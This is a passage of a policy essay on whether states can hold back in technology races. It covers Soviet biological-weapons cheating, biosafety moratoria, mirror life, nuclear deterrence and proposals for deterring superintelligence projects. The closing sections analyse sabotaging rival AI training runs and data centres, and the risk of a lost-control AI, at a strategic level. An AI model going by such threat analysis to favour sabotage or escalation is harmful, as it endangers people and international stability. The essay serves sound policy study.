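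The United States also had reason to discourage other countries from developing biological weapons. A 1964 CIA report had found that even less developed countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some chemical or biological weapons. A nuclear power had little to gain from a cheap weapon that weaker states could copy. Nixon was also under pressure at home and abroad over American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing biological weapons let him look like a peacemaker while giving up little.

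The renunciation helped produce a treaty. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention bans the development, production and possession of these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

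### Biopreparat

At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to do the opposite of what it had promised. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation but reported to a secret directorate of the Ministry of Defence. It became the civilian half of by far the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make diseases deadlier and harder to treat, including plague resistant to common antibiotics.

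The older Soviet programme had been doing badly. A Biopreparat scientist later said it was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military considered closing it. Some officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, which was also the American conclusion.

People with their own reasons to expand the programme saved it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically ambitious chemist, wanted money to rebuild Soviet biology, which decades of official pseudoscience had ruined. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, probably argued that the Americans had lied about stopping and had moved their work to universities and private companies. Most of this account comes from interviews with scientists who weren't present, because the official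 records are still secret.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no way to inspect the site. Documents at the National Security Archive show that senior Soviet officials were still discussing how to conceal the weapons programme during Gorbachev's reforms. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the military industries, sent Gorbachev a memo about biological weapons in May 1990.

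Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak and that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. He ordered an end to the programme, but the Ministry of Defence kept its own laboratories closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin took over, Russia went back to claiming that the work had always been defensive.

### Did American deception encourage it?

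The United States may have undermined its own example of restraint. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how American intelligence used a double agent, the Soviet military intelligence general Dmitri Polyakov, to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, call this deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their programme.

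Garthoff also found a reference in a Soviet archive index to a secret decree of August 1967, which called for preparations in response to American chemical and biological weapons, but he couldn't get the decree itself. The reference shows that Soviet leaders were already reacting to what they thought the Americans were doing. It isn't good evidence about the deception, because the United States did have a large programme in 1967.

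The false reports would have mattered most after 1969, when they contradicted the truth. They went to an intelligence service that, according to Zilinskas, routinely exaggerated American strength to help generals get money. Without the deception, Smirnov would still have had American articles about "ethnic weapons" and a widespread assumption that Americans lie. A Russian academic later said that whatever the United States did, the Soviet military wouldn't have believed it. The deception probably made a bad decision easier, but nobody has shown that it caused the decision.

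### Was the United States worse off for stopping?

The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for two decades, which makes this the strongest example for people who say that a rival won't stop. Yet it is hard to find anything that the United States lost by holding back. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the Soviet Union planned to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with plagues to kill the survivors, but it never used these weapons during the Cold War. If it had, an American stock of anthrax wouldn't have protected anybody, and would have added little to the destruction that American missiles could already cause. Because Soviet leaders kept their programme secret, they couldn't use it to threaten anyone.

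The United States did run a risk it didn't know about. Zilinskas writes that NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack, and nobody could have developed drugs against engineered strains without knowing they existed. More spying and more work on vaccines would have reduced this risk, and Nixon's decision allowed both. An American weapons programme might have taught its scientists more about what was possible. But it would have given Smirnov a real threat to point to, and a second country would have been making new diseases that could escape.

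York made the same kind of argument about the hydrogen bomb, that a rival may well carry on but a state with enough other weapons can tolerate that. Most of the danger from biological weapons didn't depend on which side had stopped. The known victims of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak were Soviet citizens, and a contagious strain could have spread to any country.

### Why did some rivals respond and others not?

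| First step | What the state still had | Could the rival check? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Its existing bombs and laboratories | Large tests yes, small underground ones no | Joined after seven months |
| American halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Underground tests | Yes | Signed a treaty eight weeks later |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Known sites yes, secret laboratories no | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded |
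| Soviet test halt, 1985 | A recently modernised arsenal | Mostly | Kept testing |
| American tactical withdrawals, 1991 | Strategic nuclear weapons and precision bombs | Hardly | Made similar cuts eight days later |

In all five cases the state that held back first had a secure fallback, so it could take the risk and didn't suffer much if the rival didn't follow. But the fallback can't explain why some rivals followed and others didn't, because every state that went first had one. Being able to see the other side's restraint doesn't explain it well either. The United States kept testing even though it could see that Gorbachev had stopped, while in 1991 both sides held back with almost no way to check on each other.

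Whether other governments could see what the Soviet Union was doing mattered more for what happened afterwards. The Soviet Union couldn't resume large tests in secret, so Kennedy could respond within days. But it could hide Biopreparat, and Western governments learned its true scale only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989.

The best predictor of whether a rival will match a state's restraint is whether it already wanted to cut back. Moscow reciprocated in 1991, when it was short of money and afraid of losing its own warheads. Washington did not in 1985, because it had new weapons to test. Bidgood and Revill similarly suggest that unilateral initiatives work best when weapons development has levelled off on both sides and there is already some trust. But the argument becomes circular if a rival's response is used as the evidence that it wanted to cut back. If the Soviet germ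 weapons programme had closed in the late 1960s, the military's doubts about it at the time would have looked like such evidence too.

Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, so five cases are too few to separate their effects. The cases also aren't independent, because all involve the same two countries and the memory of 1961 affected the decision of 1985. Bidgood and Revill, who compare only three cases, warn against generalising from them.

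Governments also tend to hold back when they have little to lose. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 just after a big series of tests, Nixon gave up biological weapons that his generals didn't much want, and Bush gave up nuclear artillery shells that had become a liability. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the record about giving up weapons that a state can do without, but very little about giving up one that its leaders think will decide the contest.

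## Can biology be slowed while rivals keep working?

Biologists have sometimes held back from research they badly wanted to do, whereas the superpowers mostly gave up weapons they could do without. The research had civilian benefits, and its dangers could cross any border. Other laboratories could usually have carried on with it, so the biologists' experience is relevant to premise 3, that restraint lowers the risk of disaster.

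### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. The technique, called recombinant DNA, could lead to cheap medicines and new ways to study genes. But some of the scientists most involved in the work feared that a harmful new bacterium might escape from a laboratory.

According to the reference article *Asilomar Conference*, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg proposed in April 1974 a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In Science that July, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments with DNA from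 animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. Most other work with recombinant DNA could go on.

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but they all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, after the moratorium had lasted seven months, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines.

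The new terms matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Routine experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and the most dangerous remained off limits. The conference led to formal NIH guidelines in 1976, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia records, and other countries adopted similar rules. NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, when experience suggested the early fears had been too great. NIH still uses a version of them, but its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement.

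Biologists had little reason to break the moratorium, because they had to publish their work to get credit for it, and publishing would have exposed them. This deterrent didn't apply to secret military work such as Biopreparat's.

No country seems to have lost ground because of the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique while the moratorium was still in force, and investors founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use it, in 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to do such research, temporarily halted it that year and then passed local safety rules. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that Biogen later chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because the rules were clear and consistent. The city became the world's leading centre for biotechnology. It would probably have done well anyway with Harvard and MIT there,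 but the rules evidently didn't drive the industry out.

The guidelines did make one group lose a race. In 1978 several American teams were trying to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines allowed the Harvard team to work with the human gene only in a maximum-security laboratory, so the team flew to a British military one at Porton Down. Genentech's team won with insulin genes it had built chemically, which the guidelines didn't cover. Genentech was also American, so Harvard's loss didn't set the United States back.

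Longer delays can hurt a country more. The German company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with engineered bacteria in Frankfurt, but political opposition and lawsuits kept the plant from opening until 1998. By then its foreign competitors had been selling insulin made this way for years.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other microbe in ways that can make it more harmful or help it spread. Scientists do it to predict how diseases might evolve and to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The public dispute began in 2011, when a Dutch team and an American one made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Government advisers wanted to publish the papers without some of the details. Undark's *The Long, Contentious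 Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that this proved unworkable, so they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Both papers came out in 2012.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments that might make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. It also asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra stage of review for such grants. It is hard to point to any commercial or military advantage that another country gained in those three years.

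The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave White House science officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later NIH stopped considering new grants for such work, and in June it said it would suspend existing ones, Reason (2025) reported.

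The government took until July 2026 to finish the replacement. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for experiments with a substantial risk of any of seven results, such as making a microbe more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board must review projects that might fall under the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover purely computational work unless it involves certain foreign partners. It also doesn't cover most privately funded work, which the government would need new legislation to stop.

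The policy isn't fully working yet. Agencies had 90 days to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the affected projects on hold until the board and guidance are in place. About half of the 40 projects are on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still listed no NIH guidance.

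Even some scientists who wanted tighter control dislike the result. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who said that agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The tuberculosis projects are a fair example, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

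Whether the ban's benefits outweigh that drawback depends on how likely laboratory accidents are, which people disagree about. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) says that such accidents probably caused both COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu. Many scientists think the evidence on COVID-19 favours an animal source.

The argument "if we don't, they will" is weak in biology because each laboratory adds its own risk. If two countries each have a 1% chance per year of an accident that starts a pandemic, the combined risk is about 2%. If one of them stops, the risk falls to 1%, even though the other continues. In a race to superintelligence, by contrast, one country's slowdown might only change who gets there first.

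This benefit disappears if the work moves abroad. The American policy partly addresses this by barring American funding for life-sciences research in "countries of concern" and requiring American safety standards elsewhere, but it can't stop a foreign government from funding the same experiments.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are left-handed or right-handed, like gloves. Every known organism builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which may be useful as drugs. According to BBC Science Focus, they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions.

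Mirror life would be an organism made entirely of reversed molecules. Nobody has made one yet, and *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of two Japanese symposia, estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away. The properties that make mirror drugs attractive would be alarming in a mirror bacterium. Immune systems might not recognise it and natural predators might not eat it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants and might be impossible to eradicate.

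In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than they thought. The group included researchers from Tianjin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Another member, Kate Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells. She told *Scientific American* ("Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn") that she could list the remaining steps and that the idea was no longer science fiction.

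In February 2025, at a conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal along the same lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The Sloan Foundation refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms, Particle News reports. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 lists them among the things that federal money can't support. No government has yet banned them by law.

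The people who signed the appeal still had to decide which research to prohibit. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes two articles in Nature on that question, one by Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecules in China. A ban on mirror bacteria would hinder drug developers very little, but a ban on all large mirror molecules could hinder them a lot.

Restraint is much easier with mirror life than it was with the hydrogen bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that mirror life is still some way off and by most accounts has no substantial benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage. Because the work is years away, no company sells mirror bacteria and no army has plans for them. The US National Science Foundation's two 2019 grants for related research totaled less than $4 million, according to Particle News. The harm would also reach everyone, including whoever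 released the organism.

That means the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. A second mirror bacterium wouldn't protect anybody from the first, so a state has no reason to make one even if it is sure that its rival will. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), reaches the same conclusion and recommends that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying to.

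An American promise alone wouldn't keep the world safe, because a single success anywhere could be irreversible. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work openly with China in particular, since the materials and skills exist in many countries. They warn that an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The Carnegie Endowment recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger action by governments.

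All this assumes that people accept the scientists' assessment of the danger. Kalra and colleagues note that some might reject it, or think they could control a mirror organism or use it as a weapon. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a reason to take that seriously, because its leaders kept working on diseases that could have spread to their own people. Scientists have also given up almost nothing so far by holding back. Some of the appeal's signatories argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint has to become policy, because a determined bad actor would be very hard to stop once the technology existed.

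### The case for speed

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study what the field means for American security. In its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the commission warned that China had treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years and was quickly becoming dominant. It thought the United States had about three years to respond, and asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years.

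Besides the money, the commission wanted a national coordinating office, simpler regulation, an investment fund for young companies, better biological data, and limits on the use of certain Chinese suppliers. It presented this as a two-track strategy to speed up American innovation and slow China down. Its main reason for hurrying was that biotechnology could have a sudden breakthrough, as AI did with ChatGPT, after which the country in second place might never catch up.

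History only partly supports that fear. Recombinant DNA was one of biology's biggest breakthroughs, and European and Japanese companies were using it within a few years. The commission's worry about supplies is better founded. A country that makes most of a rival's medicines could withhold them in a crisis, and the rival would need years to build new factories even if its scientists knew how to make the drugs.

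Most of these proposals do not involve the most dangerous research. A country can develop drugs, crops and new materials without making pathogens more contagious or creating mirror bacteria, and the commission also asked Congress to support safe and secure research. A month later, in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, its order against gain-of-function work, the White House sought to balance preventing catastrophe with "driving global leadership in biotechnology". Some safeguards hardly slow anyone down. From July 2027, for example, scientists with NIH grants will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also covers both DNA screening and the strength of American industry.

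The two aims conflict in places. A vague ban that delays tuberculosis research slows the kind of medicine the commission wants to speed up. Slowing China down also makes it harder to win Chinese cooperation on mirror life, which Kalra and colleagues consider essential. The July 2026 policy already bars federal funding for joint research carried out in countries of concern.

The hardest conflict is over the tools that could be used to make mirror life. Biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch, and chemists are learning to make larger mirror molecules. Both kinds of work have good uses, but together they bring mirror life closer. A government can forbid the creation of mirror life today at almost no cost to its industry. If it waits until the tools would let many laboratories create it, it may have to restrict the tools as well, and by then companies in both countries will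 depend on them.

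## Does deterrence make a race safe?

Unlike a second mirror bacterium, a second nuclear arsenal can protect its owner from the first. This is premise 7, that strength deters. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make the act not worth doing. If deterrence is reliable enough, rival states can race without fighting, and the case for restraint becomes somewhat less urgent.

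### Why nuclear weapons can make leaders careful

For most of history, an army had to defeat the other side's army before it could destroy the other side's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that step, a point that the political scientist James Fearon credits to the strategist Thomas Schelling in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's, and a tiny economy. A country like that would once have needed a powerful ally to survive. Now its own nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

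Deterrence only works if the weapons can survive an attack. A state has a secure second-strike force if it could still retaliate after the worst attack its enemy could launch, for example because some of its missiles are on submarines. Even if an attack destroyed 99% of an arsenal of 1,000 warheads, the ten left could destroy ten cities. Striking first would gain nothing, so neither side has to hurry in a crisis. If both sides kept all their missiles on open launch pads, each would want to fire before it lost them, and would suspect the other of wanting the same.

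In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, made the best-known argument that nuclear weapons keep the peace. He argued that leaders start conventional wars because they can imagine winning with few losses, as many did in 1914, but that nobody can imagine winning a nuclear war that way. A leader doesn't have to be wise or good at calculating to be deterred, because even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs almost anything a leader could gain from war. Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful.

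He also thought that a state with a secure second-strike force gains little by building more weapons, much as the General Advisory Committee had argued about the hydrogen bomb. So deterrence theory, in its strongest form, gives a state a reason to stop racing once it has such a force.

No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war. India and Pakistan fought for about two months in 1999, in the mountains around Kargil, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. More than 1,000 people died, but India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir. India's restraint supports Waltz's argument, but Pakistan had first sent troops across the line even though it knew both countries had the bomb.

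### False alarms

Waltz treated each state as a single decision-maker. Scott Sagan, who debated him in print, studied the organisations that look after the weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he argued that these organisations have their own routines and interests, hide their mistakes, and run systems so complicated that small faults combine in ways nobody expected. Backup systems can make this worse, because they add parts that can fail.

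One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no practice alerts, so they thought a war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them.

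The fighters' missiles were for shooting down bombers, so the immediate danger was an accident over the Midwest rather than an attack on the Soviet Union. The case still fits Sagan's theory well, because a device meant to protect the weapons nearly sent them into the air.

The second alarm came on 9 November 1979, when data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system. Screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the bomber command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

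People caught both mistakes and no war followed, as someone who agrees with Waltz can point out, but that doesn't tell us how likely people are to catch the next one. A small yearly risk also adds up. If deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts 50 years without failing is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one failure.

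| Chance of failure each year | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Chance of no failure in 77 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 46% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 21% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | 2% |

The last column covers the period since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. A peaceful record of that length makes a yearly risk of 5% hard to believe, but it would not be surprising if the risk were 0.1% or 1%. We therefore can't tell from the record whether deterrence is likely to last for centuries or only for decades.

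Rendall and colleagues call it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. They are right if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the total risk would never exceed 14%. A society that depends on deterrence has to keep making it safer, and can't treat a decade without nuclear war as proof that it is safe enough.

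### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Fearon thinks even a very advanced AI would probably leave nuclear deterrence in place. To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy completely or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even if only 1,000 steps were essential, each with an independent 99.9% chance of success, the whole strike would work just 37% of the time. The defender can make this harder with decoys, or by moving its launchers at random, which no intelligence could predict without the physical information that determines the moves.

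Fearon gives similar reasons for doubting that a perfect defence is possible. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could hide bombs near the enemy's ports or smuggle them into its cities. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, governments could put missile submarines in large lakes inside their own borders, out of reach of enemy ships.

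Fearon admits that these countermeasures have their own dangers. A bomb hidden in a foreign harbour is harder to keep safe than a missile in a silo. AI might also improve a first strike enough to make both sides nervous in a crisis, even if no sensible leader would attempt one. Rendall and colleagues add that faster warfare leaves less time for decisions, which could push governments to let AI make some of them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic missile-launch system, known as the "dead hand". The officers in 1979 had a few minutes to compare their screens with the radars, and a more automated system might not have given them that chance. AI could therefore increase the yearly risk of failure even if every submarine stayed hidden.

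Fearon's argument is weakest for superintelligence. He says he can't usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of, and prefers to ask what it couldn't do. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare speculation about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if an AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. This also counts against racing, because people would have reason to fear such an AI even if their own country built it first.

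People who want to race also can't easily rely on both premises 6 and 7 at full strength. If a secure nuclear force protects its owner against a rival with much better AI, coming second isn't ruinous, at least for a nuclear power, so there is less reason to race. If AI can defeat that force, coming second may be ruinous, but the familiar kind of deterrence no longer works.

### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

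In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a new kind of deterrence for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built superintelligence. A rival that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else, so other states would have reason to disable the project before it was finished.

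Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already exists. A state could start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack the computers that control cooling and power. If all that failed, it could bomb the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each government would expect this and avoid rushing to build superintelligence. The proposal uses deterrence to enforce restraint because Hendrycks and colleagues don't believe that states would keep a moratorium without a threat behind it.

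For this kind of deterrence to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are doing, recognise which projects would justify an attack, disable those projects, and avoid starting a war in the process. Critics have challenged all four requirements.

The first problem is observing a rival's project. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that doing this reliably is harder than the proposal assumes. A large data centre is easy to find, but its exterior doesn't show how capable the AI inside is. David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Hendrycks and colleagues say that threats of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a state that can't see the project doesn't know when to carry out its threat, so it may need the inspections first.

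Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors without people. Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late, because a decisive weapon might follow soon after. The line is also easy to approach gradually. Better programming models speed up AI research whether or not anyone built them for that purpose, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role. A rival would have to judge from outside when people were contributing so little that the line had been crossed.

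Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think a red line can be useful without being precise. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. This is a fair point about attacks, which everybody already considers hostile, but it is less convincing when applied to a research project that its owner considers normal business.

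### Can sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. AI developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides down but didn't stop either.

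The threat of sabotage also gives a state little reason to give up its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged.

Suppose success would be worth V, the attempt costs K, and sabotage stops it with probability q. Trying is worth (1 − q)V − K, and giving up is worth 0. The threat works only if

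q > 1 − K/V.

If the attempt costs 5% of what success would be worth, sabotage has to be more than 95% likely to work. Now suppose the attacker also does damage worth P to other targets whenever it stops the project. The condition becomes

q > (V − K)/(V + P).

If P is as large as V, a 48% chance of stopping the project is enough. The threat is much stronger, but only because it is now a threat to do enormous damage to another country. Abecassis describes the same choice. Threatening to make a project fail is relatively safe but probably too weak, while threatening wider punishment could be strong enough but could easily lead to war.

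Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. If rivals attack only the most dangerous methods, they also give the state a reason to choose safer ones. But this is a more modest claim than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests. The threat of sabotage may slow a race without preventing it, and the extra time only makes AI safer if someone uses it for safety research.

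### Would the threat be believable?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including a clear red line, knowing who attacked, and near-certainty that retaliation will succeed. They argue that AI sabotage lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Most importantly, the target might retaliate. America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese attack on an American data centre would risk nuclear war, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence.

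Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this criticism judges the proposal by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas mutual sabotage would disable a project before it became dangerous. Sabotage can work even if nobody finds out who did it. This answers some of the seven points but not the worry about escalation, which is greater for the side that has to act first.

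Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear bomb. But China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, as they mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. That case is closer in this respect because China, though it didn't have the bomb yet, had a large army and a possible protector in Moscow. The United States left the programme alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

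Sagan's objection applies to sabotage as well. Agencies in both countries would watch for signs of a dangerous project and keep attacks ready. They could mistake an ordinary equipment upgrade for such a project, or an ordinary equipment failure for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence could cause a premature attack, but think any race to superintelligence carries that risk and that agreed rules would reduce it.

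Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are both easier to see than a model's abilities. But states would then have to restrict AI while it is still harmless and give up some of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also want better monitoring, so the two proposals are closer than their titles suggest. The more a system of sabotage relies on inspection and agreement, the more it resembles agreed restraint, though states would punish cheating more violently than under most agreements.

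### When would a state attack first?

A preventive attack is a strike meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes such attacks more or less likely and applies its framework to AGI. The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe AI can do. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma this creates for anyone who advises governments. Leaders who don't understand how powerful AI could become can't prepare for it, but leaders who do understand have more reason to attack.

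Believing that AI will be powerful isn't enough reason for a leader to attack a rival. Suppose a leader sees a 50% chance that superintelligence would be decisive, a 50% chance that the rival would get it first without an attack, and a 50% chance that an attack would stop the rival. If these are independent, an attack has only a one-in-eight chance of preventing the disaster the leader fears. The leader has to weigh that chance against the risk of immediate nuclear war.

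Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, and think that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But those doubts could disappear quickly if one country's AI were visibly improving itself from week to week, and all three estimates might then rise together. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, which would have changed the balance of power far less than superintelligence would. Taiwan also produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a race could make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous even if no one attacked a data centre.

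Some RAND researchers want to reduce the temptation without threatening sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry better able to withstand an attack, without slowing its technical progress.

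Hendrycks and colleagues propose nearly the opposite: leaving data centres vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union left their cities vulnerable when they limited missile defences in 1972. Cold War experience supports both sides. Protecting missiles made nuclear deterrence more stable because it preserved the ability to retaliate, while protecting cities threatened to make a first strike safer for the country launching it. A well-protected data centre might look to a rival like either the missiles or the cities. The rival can ignore the computers inside if it thinks they merely keep the economy running, but if it thinks they are building superintelligence, better protection gives it a reason to attack before the protection is complete.

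### Could a faster race be safer?

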